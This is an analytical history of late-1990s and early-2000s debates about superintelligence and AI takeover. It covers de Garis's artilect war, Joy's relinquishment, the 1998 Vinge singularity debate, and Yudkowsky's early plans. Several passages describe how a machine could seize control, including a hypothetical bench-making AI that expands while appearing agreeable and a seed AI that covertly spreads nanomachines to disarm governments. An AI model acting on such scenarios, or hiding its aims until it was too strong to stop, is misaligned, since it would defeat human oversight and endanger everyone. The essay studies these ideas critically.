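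The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already centred his forecast on humans merging with machines. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) described Kurzweil's vision as a utopia in which humans gradually replace themselves with robotic technology and become nearly immortal. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

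If all humans became machines, there would be no humans left for machines to enslave. But Vinge worried in 1993 that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He wrote that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, and that a mind engineers built from scratch might be kinder. In Moravec's scenario, humans were banned from becoming robots on Earth for a similar reason. The robot companies had laws built in, but a human who became a robot would have none.

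Joy doubted that the people who went through this process would still be human. Hugo de Garis (2001) quantified this objection in *The Artilect War*, claiming that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could in principle compute trillions of times more than a brain. If someone added one to their head, only about a trillionth of their thinking would be human. The figure is extravagant, but the objection would still hold if the machine part did only a hundred times as much thinking as the brain. Merging also prevents conflict only if everyone does it at the same rate, which de Garis thought obviously would not happen.

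### De Garis and the war over artilects

De Garis expected people, rather than machines, to do most of the killing. He predicted that humanity would split into two camps over whether to build artilects, machines he imagined as godlike. The Cosmists would want to build them as the next step in evolution. The Terrans would refuse, because nobody could be certain that an artilect would treat humans better than humans treat mosquitoes. Terrans would believe that only never building the machines could eliminate this risk, and would consider it reasonable to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people.

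In a later summary of the book, de Garis added that the Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed, because they would lose if they waited. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. War could therefore break out over artilects that would have been harmless, if enough people feared them.

De Garis's predicted death toll is much less convincing. He put deaths at about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, then extrapolated to billions by the late twenty-first century, which he called "gigadeath". Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He had better evidence that the question divides people. He often asked his lecture audiences to vote, expecting about 10% to be Cosmists, but usually 40% to 60% were. However, people who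 attend lectures on artificial brains are not a representative sample, and their votes had no consequences for them.

*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, by the programmer Hal Finney (1997), noted that de Garis's scenario was close to Moravec's, since machines leave for space in both. Moravec expected the machines to leave the Earth alone for some time, while de Garis expected the Terrans to chase and destroy the Cosmists.

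De Garis wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", but he called himself a Terran in public because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop people like him. He kept building artificial brains, arguing that human-level machines were decades away and useful robots would come first. He wanted the public debate to start early enough for people to decide before the machines became dangerous.

### What a worthy successor would need

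De Garis explained why he was a Cosmist by imagining an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so they can never evolve into anything larger. There would be no animals, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. He argued that if this would be a tragedy, so would refusing to build artilects. Multicellular organisms have eaten enormous numbers of bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks the world is worse for it.

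The story leaves out how much people have to lose. Bacteria, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing and have no plans, so losing them harms nobody. Replacing people would be a good outcome only if the successors' lives were worth at least as much as what the change destroyed. That depends first on whether the successors experience anything.

Leslie thought it far from clear that computers would ever be conscious, however smart they became, and said that without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. Good had made a similar point in 1970, when he gave a world of unconscious machines a value of zero. When Platt raised this doubt with Moravec, Moravec replied that a robot could act conscious and claim to be conscious, and asked how anyone could prove that it wasn't. His reply may be a fair reason to treat a robot politely, but it is a poor reason to let robots replace everyone,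 because nobody would be left to benefit if the robots were not conscious.

Replacing humans with conscious machines could still turn out badly, because the machines could be miserable. In the future Moravec described, space is full of parasites, and anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours gets eaten. He expected foresight to settle most conflicts peacefully, but if he was wrong and the losers can suffer, the result could be worse than an empty universe.

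The successors would also need values that people have reason to care about. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, wrote that intelligent machines "share our goals and values" and so count as children of our minds. But in his 1994 account, the Exes redesign themselves, the laws inside them fade, and a Darwinian process determines which principles survive. He thought decency would last because immortal beings have long memories, which makes a good reputation worth having. This would protect anyone with something to trade, but humans on Earth would have very little to offer beings that surpass them at everything, so the argument gives them no protection.

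Even if our successors were happy and decent, it would still matter how they replaced us, because billions of people would rather not die for a better species. Moravec gave Platt two answers to this within a few minutes. He said that progress is "inflicted on people" in the way that evolution is, and also that he only wanted to give people a choice, because they could decide whether to buy each new robot. But choosing to buy a robot cleaner does not mean agreeing to extinction, and people who bought nothing would disappear along with everyone else.

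### Joy and relinquishment

Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, while sitting with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy read part of Kurzweil's book and found a long passage in it especially disturbing. On the next page he learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs.

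Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became so complicated that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Butler had described much the same dependence in 1863. Kaczynski did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. He also predicted that if humans kept control, a tiny elite would hold it and no longer need everyone else.

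*Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000) gives a short version of a warning that Joy first delivered as a talk in October 1999. The *Wired* essay followed in April 2000. Joy expected computers a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, enough to build an intelligent robot, and thought it a small step from there to robots that copy themselves. He thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) shared this danger. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a machine or microbe that copies itself can spread out of control, and a small group with the right knowledge could release it. Joy had spent decades trying to make software reliable, and he doubted that designers would do any better with a new species.

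Joy also considered escaping into space and building shields against runaway technology. He thought that escape would leave most people behind and the dangers might follow, and that shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that people should give up some technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he called relinquishment. His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, before the international convention of 1972.

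The convention is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Soviet Union joined it and still secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy recognized another difference, that companies were developing the new technologies to sell. Inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets to some degree. He also did not say which research on robots should stop. Such research is harder to define in a treaty than a weapon is, because the same faster chip can run a payroll or a robot.

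The authors compare as follows:

| Author | What happens to people | By what process | Is it bad? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Comfortable retirement, then extinction or conversion into machines | Robots outcompete them | No, the machines are our children | Build them, then bow out |
| Warwick | Slavery | Smarter machines dominate, partly through the military | Yes | Agree a treaty; later, upgrade humans |
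| Kurzweil | They become nearly immortal | They merge with machines | No, if they get through it | Go ahead |
| de Garis | Billions die, and artilects might kill the rest | People fight over whether to build artilects | Yes, but never building artilects would also be a tragedy | Debate it now and decide in time |
| Leslie | Computers might replace them | AI researchers or the computers themselves bring it about | Yes | Reject philosophies that make extinction acceptable |
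| Joy | Possible extinction, or loss of their humanity | Technologies that copy themselves escape control | Yes | Relinquish the most dangerous research |

Before Joy published anything, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis replied to him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant merging with robots, and he may have been right about how people would react. But in Kaczynski's passage, people lose control by getting used to each step.

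Other people told Joy that experts had already written about these dangers. The extropian philosopher Max More made a similar complaint in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work and called his ideas on relinquishment unrealistic. The first charge is partly fair, because Joy discussed Drexler, Moravec and Leslie but not Good or Vinge. Joy answered such critics that knowing about a danger is no excuse for doing nothing.

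It is harder to say whether relinquishment was unrealistic. Vinge had already argued that a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first, and Moravec had told Platt that most people would starve if technology went backwards. Joy could accept Moravec's point, since he wanted to stop some research but keep the technology people already had. His answer to Vinge was weaker. He hoped that countries could agree on what to give up and inspect one another, but expected strong resistance to the inspections. He also relied on scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if doing so ended their own careers.

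## The 1998 debate on Vernor Vinge's singularity

Most of these writers assumed that machines much smarter than people would end up in charge. The economist Robin Hanson thought discussions of the singularity were too unfocused to test ideas like this, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler were invited but did not contribute. Hanson published the comments with Vinge's replies as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians mailing list in September. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the exchange in 2013 and credited it to Brin, Broderick and colleagues.

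Hanson was disappointed with the result. Vinge had reduced his position to the claims that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technology kept advancing for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how fast everything would happen, but Hanson complained that he would not defend them. Hanson wrote that all that was left of the singularity was that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

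The exchange contributed more to a question Hanson had not asked, which was whether a machine might take over the world. To do so, it would have to get far ahead of people, stay ahead of its rivals, and have some reason to use its lead. The commentators disagreed about each of these conditions.

### The wall across the future

Arguing about any of this would have little point if nobody could know anything about life after the singularity. Vinge (1993) described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he liked to compare people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people.

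Bostrom replied that Vinge's singularity combined three claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made the last claim part of the definition. This claim implies that people know little about the world after the singularity and cannot find out more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell which actions would help.

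Hanson objected to the goldfish. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, so he expected them to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. On the mailing list, Hal Finney found something to say even for insects. A butterfly that avoids large animals has made a correct prediction about humans, at the level of detail that butterflies deal in. People might predict a few simple things about far superior minds in the same way. (The butterfly's rule is no help against insecticide, though.)

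Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be beyond us, but said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He added that if the change came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans would be like.

### How fast would machines improve?

Vinge expected machines to improve extremely fast. Hanson described how some people imagined this, with a single engineer working on the task of making itself 1% smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If the next one is no harder, the slightly smarter engineer finishes it slightly sooner, and so on. The time for all the improvements, however many there are, adds up to a finite number:

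1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

The engineer would become infinitely intelligent in under eight and a half years. Hanson thought this was the wrong model, because people make the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is a little harder than the last, the result changes completely:

| How hard each 1% improvement is | Time for intelligence to double | Time to double again | What happens later |
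|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 50 months | 25 months | Explodes within 101 months |
| 1% harder than the last | 70 months | 70 months | Keeps growing at a steady rate |
| 2% harder than the last | 100 months | 200 months | Slows down more and more |

Nobody in the debate knew which row was right, but Hanson had some evidence for the lower ones. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers get better at their jobs more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had become harder too.

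Hanson made a related argument about the whole economy. Faster thinking reduces the cost of some kinds of work, but only once. If an economy grows by 3% a year and new machines raise its output by half, it gains the equivalent of about 14 years of growth and may then return to growing by 3%. A permanently higher growth rate requires gains to keep coming faster than before, and Hanson did not think Vinge had shown that they would.

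One weakness of Hanson's examples is that no student, factory worker or chip designer could redesign the brain they were thinking with. Finney also suggested that computers had not yet sped up progress because they did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, but that at the rate they were improving they would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the econommight double only every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. But at that rate the economy would grow 32-fold in a decade, compared with about a third at 3% a year. That could be far too fast for any government to keep up with, even if it did not count as Vinge's singularity.

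Max More, the extropian philosopher who would criticize Joy two years later, doubted the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence for a different reason. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but he pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to build anything smarter than themselves. A faster mind would get stuck on the same problems unless it also had better ideas about intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, wrote that if engineers who could already model a small insect's mind were given a million times more memory and speed, they would only get "a lot of very fast insects".

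In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's objection the best one raised. He replied that a machine with human abilities would also have a computer's speed and understand its own program, but he conceded that More could be right.

Vinge also proposed a law that supported the sceptics, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so a computer with a million units of power would be just twice as effective as one with a thousand. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure effectiveness. But when he ranked his scenarios on the mailing list, he placed a world where people never learn to manage complex software second, behind a very fast takeoff.

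He also suggested a way to tell which of these worlds was coming. If engineers kept building their largest systems from deterministic software, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, the singularity was probably on its way. The large language models of 2026 fit the second description fairly well, since engineers train them instead of programming their behavior step by step.

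### More's surge

More also doubted that a superintelligence, even one that appeared suddenly, could transform the world in days or weeks. It would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need money and help from people, companies and other machines, most of which would work more slowly than it did. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize themselves around the machines.

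He thought the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. One or a few would not speed up the economy much. If superintelligence came from combining people with machines, which he found most likely, it could spread quickly and change would accelerate, but the old rules of economics would still apply. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote.

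The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford similarly argued that anyone who raced ahead of the rest of humanity would still need supplies, as well as protection from the envious and outraged people left behind. Vinge answered that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on anyone else.

More allowed for this if advanced nanotechnology and robots arrived before superintelligence. Bostrom thought the order might not matter, because a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If he was right, the delay More described would last only until the machine had built better tools. More could reply that inventing those tools would also take money, experiments and cooperation.

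### Could anyone get far enough ahead?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, asked whether new technology would spread faster than a leading group could extend its lead. A group that gets a useful technology early is more likely to get the next one early too, so small leads can grow. But others can buy the technology, read about it or copy it. In 1980s Sweden, people called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, because hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998, mobile phones were too common in Sweden to impress anybody.

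Sandberg did not put his question into an equation, but a simple one captures much of it. Suppose the leaders' technology doubles in power at a regular interval, and everyone else catches up with whatever the leaders had a few years earlier. Then

leaders' advantage = 2^(years behind ÷ years to double)

If the rest of the world is five years behind and technology takes 20 years to double, the leaders are about 1.2 times as powerful as everyone else. If technology doubles every year, a five-year lead makes them 32 times as powerful. The dispute about speed is therefore directly relevant to whether anyone could dominate. Faster progress would not widen the gap if copying sped up just as much, and Sandberg thought new technologies were spreading faster than they used to.

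Sandberg doubted that superintelligence would become what he called a dominant technology, one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had expected nuclear weapons to give such power, yet the United States could not stop other countries from building them. To dominate, the owner would need a technology that nothing could counter, not even simple measures such as hiding. The owner would also have to detect rival projects, be far enough ahead to prevent them, and be willing to act even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. Sandberg thought this unlikely because there would be earlier prototypes and competing groups.

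He also thought a small group would not know enough to lead in every field. As knowledge grows, a project needs more kinds of specialist, which makes the group larger. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy.

This is a good argument about groups of people, but it may not apply to a group that owns a superintelligence. If a machine is better than the best human in every field, its owners do not need to hire specialists. They could also copy it, as Bostrom had pointed out in 1997. Sandberg acknowledged that he had assumed little about technologies that increase intelligence, and that it was not obvious whether they would spread power or concentrate it.

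Bostrom took the opposite view to Sandberg's. On the mailing list that September, he defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by physics and the standards it sets for itself. His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form fairly soon. In November, he explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones, and that its goal could be to let everyone live as they liked without coercion. A singleton could therefore come about with or without a takeover. In these posts, Bostrom stated the thesis without arguing for it and referred readers to a "very unfinished" paper, so he did not answer Sandberg's point about nuclear weapons there.

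### Would a superintelligence want to dominate?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, noticed that Vinge had skipped a step between intelligence and power. He defined a Dominant AI as one that "seizes control of all areas in which human beings regard their dominance as important". Nielsen called the common assumption that superintelligent machines would become dominant a hypothesis, and thought it far from certain. He argued that a very intelligent being might have neither the ability nor the inclination to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

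Nielsen went on to say that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, because they mostly do not compete for the same things. In what he called the Limited AI scenario, superintelligent machines might likewise settle into a niche that people hardly use, leaving humans in charge of much of their own lives. Vinge agreed that this was plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but added that, unfortunately, some "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind with humans.

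Nielsen defined dominance strictly. An AI could take over the world, controlling every army and power station, and arguably still not count as Dominant AI if it had no interest in art or sport, because people care about being in charge of those too.

Bostrom started with a superintelligence's values. He thought that its makers should be able to choose them, and that it would keep them unless someone made a serious mistake. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and take up some "worthy" goal of its own. At most that was a tendency of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not have. He wrote that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

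The example has the same form as the later, more famous one about paperclips, but Bostrom used it to make a different point, that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals. He did not suggest that anyone would build the bench machine by accident, and he mentioned the possibility of unintended values only in passing. Yet if a superintelligence keeps whatever values it starts with, a mistake in setting them could be permanent.

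In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom had given a reason to expect a superintelligence's values to last. He imagined one that understood itself completely and could rewire itself however it liked. If its makers used pleasure to motivate it to solve a physics problem, it would not bother with the problem, because it could switch on the pleasure directly. If its goal was instead to solve the problem, it could make itself believe that it had found the answer, but it would know beforehand that this would leave the problem unsolved. By the same reasoning, a machine that wants park benches has no reason to make itself want something else, since there would then be fewer benches. Bostrom called these arguments naive and very preliminary, and he suggested adding an explicit rule against the machine rewiring its own motivation.

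In December, Bostrom (1998) told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could work out people's moral system, even if nobody had written it down, and how they meant it to apply to particular cases. This would make it easier to tell the machine what people want. But a machine could understand a moral system without following it. The bench machine could work out exactly what its makers would have preferred and still go on making benches. Bostrom accepted this, since he also wanted people to build the values into the machine.

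### The track hypothesis

If values last, the values that matter most are those the first superintelligence starts with. Bostrom called this idea the track hypothesis. He expected the likely candidates to be a fairly small number of values that many of the most influential people held at about the time of the first superintelligence. Each value would define a best possible state of the world, and once history was on the track towards one of these states, it would inevitably end there. Matter throughout the colonized part of space would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take whatever form was best according to the winning value.

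He had told a deliberately silly story about this in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, in which a small difference at the beginning decides what happens to everything else. Every civilization like ours produces one of two religions, with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears inspires great zeal, wins power in one place, and uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and convert others. These methods work better as it gains power, and eventually it controls the Earth. It then begins converting the rest of the universe, perhaps into giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of God.

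The hypothesis requires that values last and that one set of them wins. Hanson had written a paper in which colonists race each other across space and burn up its resources on the way. In such a race, everyone has to do what keeps them competitive, regardless of their values. Bostrom agreed that Hanson's scenario was incompatible with a singleton, because it wasted so much from a global point of view. The hypothesis also assumes that the winners want as much of something as possible. Many people do not, and a world run on their values might have no single best state to move toward.

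Bostrom saw the existence of several possible tracks as a reason to think about them in advance. In his November message, he said that Yudkowsky expected the world after the singularity to take care of itself. Bostrom disagreed, arguing that the track the world took might depend on what people chose "between today and the final moments before the singularity".

### The bench machine at work

Suppose a furniture company ignores Bostrom's doubts and builds a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, with the goal of making as many park benches as possible. The company used to take 24 months to open a new factory, with six months spent on planning and design and 18 on permits, construction and deliveries. The superintelligence finishes the planning and design in about four and a half hours, but the rest still takes 18 months. This cuts the total time by only about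 a quarter, much as More would have expected.

If each factory makes enough money and robots to open another every 18 months, the company has 1,024 factories after 15 years and over a million after 30. This is slower than Vinge's month or two, so people would have time to notice and respond. But in any given year they might have little reason to, because a machine that needs cooperation has to make itself agreeable. It pays its suppliers well and sells useful inventions to raise money. Good described something similar in his 1970 story about the machine that gives sensible advice until nobody is willing to turn it off. In this example, More's objection bears more on when the takeover happens than on whether it does.

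More could answer that other firms would also have superintelligent machines, and that billions of people would have improved their abilities with technology. They would bid against the company for steel, and some would want to keep parks for grass. If so, the bench machine would end up as a rich manufacturer with powerful competitors. That reply works only if nobody gets too far ahead, so it depends on Sandberg being right about how technology spreads.

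The bench machine also fits Nielsen's Limited AI scenario at first, because it has no interest in elections or chess and few people would fight over making benches. But benches need steel, and if the first factory uses 0.1% of the world's supply, 1,024 such factories would need slightly more than all of it. By then the machine would be competing with hospitals and railways for steel, without ever having wanted to rule anybody. People compete with orangutans for land in the same way, rarely with any ambition to dominate them.

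Nielsen's objection would be much stronger if the company had asked for ten thousand benches. The machine could make them and stop, without needing most of the world's steel. The danger in the example comes from a goal the machine can never fully satisfy. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom had written, "Whatever a civilisation values, it can have more of it if it colonises space". He was discussing why aliens might spread through the galaxy, but by the same reasoning, a machine with an open-ended goal would have a motive to expand.

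Vinge hoped for a slow takeoff because it would be "ever so much safer". Unlike the furniture company, which only wants to make benches, the owners he described would want to dominate from the start. In his scenario, two countries each have a military programme to build a superintelligence, and both are convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. As their technology improves, they spy on each other more effectively, and the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both sides take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event".

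## Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind, 1996 to 2004

Vinge hoped for a slow takeoff, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had decided how to spend his life after reading a paragraph in one of Vinge's books, and he was 17 when he published *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. Most readers now know him for the opposite view. His 2025 book with Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

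Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By 1999 he expected that the first machine that could improve itself could also take control of the world, and he kept this belief when his view of what such a machine would do changed.

### Why the Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky recommended his essay to "all humans on the planet Earth" and promised to explain "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". About two weeks later he discussed that subject himself on the Extropians list, saying that the Powers, Vinge's name for superhuman minds, would be ethical. A subscriber called Twirlip asked how he could be so sure, and doubted that life had one meaning for everybody, since "my meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me".

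In his reply of 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky began with how people justify their goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, but stops if one is already at hand, because the trip was only a way to get the tissue. Most goals depend on other goals like this, and the chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky compared such a goal to the First Cause in theology and reasoned that it would be the same for every mind. He had not found it, so his interim goal was to build something clever enough to find it.

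Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should not give a superintelligence anything like Asimov's laws of robotics, because such laws might interfere with its ethics and backfire "in a major, major way".

The argument works only if a self-justifying goal exists and a mind that finds one would care about it. Yudkowsky gave little reason to believe either. If every chain of justification ends in something somebody wants, a Power could regard people as Twirlip regarded chickens. Yudkowsky accepted that life might have no objective meaning, but said that if so, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people were ground up for spare atoms.

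Less than two years later he admitted that he had got large parts of his essay wrong. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had once assumed that if the Powers were ethical, he would survive and become one. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He was prepared to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He said that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

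Much like Moravec, Yudkowsky reasoned that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years, so it might as well die creating something greater. So he had accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone well before he saw this as a reason to be careful.

### Three questions about a superintelligence's motives

In *Singularity Analysis*, his long response to the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky reduced the fate of humanity to three questions. Would superintelligent machines need atoms, or would they have all the power they could use? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they upgrade people by force? He gave an outcome for each combination:

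| Need atoms? | Value humans? | Upgrade by force? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Efficiency decides | They become superintelligent or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent |
| No | Yes | No | They live in a simulated world until they "grow up" |
| No | No | Does not arise | They get all the computing capacity they want, or the machines leave them alone |

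He added that if the machines both needed atoms and valued humans, perhaps only the "valuable" part of each person would remain.

People die in only one row of the table, but they don't control the outcome in any row. Even in the last row, they survive because the machines happen to have no use for their atoms. Yudkowsky did not say which row was likely. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and found that the arguments changed every month.

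Yudkowsky thought that building a machine to value people would not work, because "questions of morality are questions of truth" and truths last longer than lies in a mind that keeps getting smarter. He used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts out less capable than a person and rewrites its own design. As it improved itself, it would repeatedly re-examine its goals. An imposed goal would have to survive every examination, and if it was lost once, nothing would bring it back. He gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, the logical goals were certain to prevail over imposed ones, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. Even if they could lose in principle, he thought they would almost certainly prevail.

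As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that intelligent people have long replaced the goals evolution gave them with goals of their own. He mocked transhumanists who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the singularity. But people who override one desire usually do so for the sake of another. A monk gives up chocolate because he wants to serve God, and logic alone would not make him do it if he didn't care about God. An argument could convince the park-bench machine that benches have no deep justification, but the machine would stop making them only if it wanted its goals to have one. That same year, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it.

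Yudkowsky listed the possibility that superintelligences could end up with "essentially arbitrary goals", perhaps ones that humans had programmed into them. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned readers that programming goals into a superintelligence was incredibly dangerous and that they must not try it. Within three years he was working on how to do it safely.

### When self-improvement runs away

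More had asked why a machine as intelligent as a person should go on to become much more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered with a model that relates power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware a program has, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

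He described this in words and in terms of the slope of efficiency against intelligence. Engineers would call the important number the loop gain. With the hardware held fixed,

loop gain = (efficiency gained per point of intelligence) × (intelligence gained per point of efficiency)

Suppose programmers raise a machine's intelligence by 10 points on some scale. If the loop gain is g, the machine's first round of self-improvement adds 10 × g points, the next adds 10 × g², and so on:

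total gain = 10 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …)

With a gain of 0.5, the increases are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. They add up to 20 points, and the machine stops there until somebody improves it again. With a gain of 1.1, the increases are 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on. The first ten add up to 159 points and the first fifty to about 11,600, and the total keeps growing without limit. Yudkowsky called the first case a bottleneck. He called the place where the reaction begins to sustain itself the "Transcend Point".

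The threshold is a gain of 1, but passing it once isn't enough. If the gain were 1.1 for the first ten increases and then dropped to 0.5, the total would level off at about 183 points. The sum also leaves out how long each round takes, which was the subject of Hanson's model. If each round took a year, people would have plenty of time to react to a machine with a gain of 1.1.

Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come before AI reached human level. A program can easily tune code that already exists, but to design new abilities it must understand its own architecture. His example was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new domains. He guessed that this would be the last bottleneck, but attached "no great force" to the guess.

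He also strengthened More's objection by noting that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at about that level. Yudkowsky had himself proposed "Algernon's Law", which held that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, and he admitted that it seemed to support More. He replied that genes and development, rather than people themselves, wire human brains. That process is far less intelligent than the person it produces, so the human plateau is weak evidence of a limit for a machine that can redesign itself.

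Spare hardware could make the jump larger. If the first seed AI were badly written, it might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it had made itself as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of its hardware to match its old intelligence and could use the other 99% to improve on it. If programmers wrote efficient code from the start, the machine might have no spare hardware and could stay at human level for years, though Yudkowsky thought ten at most. Overall, he expected a pause followed by "a sharp snap upwards".

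All of this depends on the size of the loop gain, which he had not measured. Fifteen years after his first model, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a next step in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Each side in the argument would formalize its assumptions about the returns on improving a mind, so that everyone could see which assumptions history had already contradicted.

### Outrunning nanotechnology

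In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued for hurrying to build a seed AI, even if it might kill everyone. He thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, and that only a superintelligence could prevent this. He worried more about armies using nanotechnology on purpose than about runaway machines consuming the planet by accident. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack such limits.

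To see how urgent this was, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first:

- nanotechnology by about 2010, or earlier
- AI by 2020
- copying human minds into computers by 2040

AI was therefore about ten years too late, but he thought it was relatively easy to speed up. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. (He owned a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt, which he admitted his own schedule made "a touch unrealistic".)

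In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued against trying to slow nanotechnology down. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave nanotechnology to terrorists and rogue states, and would encourage politicians to regulate AI as well. He wrote that steering the future by suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

Yudkowsky's plan began with volunteers writing an AI that helped companies debug their software. An industry would grow up around it and pay for better AI, which a nonprofit institute would use to build a seed AI and run it quietly on a rented supercomputer. If governments banned the work, Yudkowsky was prepared to move it to Australia or China, or underground.

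At the end of Yudkowsky's plan, the institute would have a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The new superintelligence would use this equipment to develop full nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Tiny machines would spread around the world and copy themselves in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The superintelligence would reveal itself only then. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people died every day and that these deaths would stop.

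This is a takeover, because a small private group would start a machine that disarmed every government on Earth without the consent of anyone outside the group. Yudkowsky presented it as the good outcome, and said the machines would also keep "the newborn Mind safe from humanity".

He also defined failure unusually, as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the singularity for good. A superintelligence that killed everyone would not count, because the superintelligence itself would survive. He did say that widespread war and billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure.

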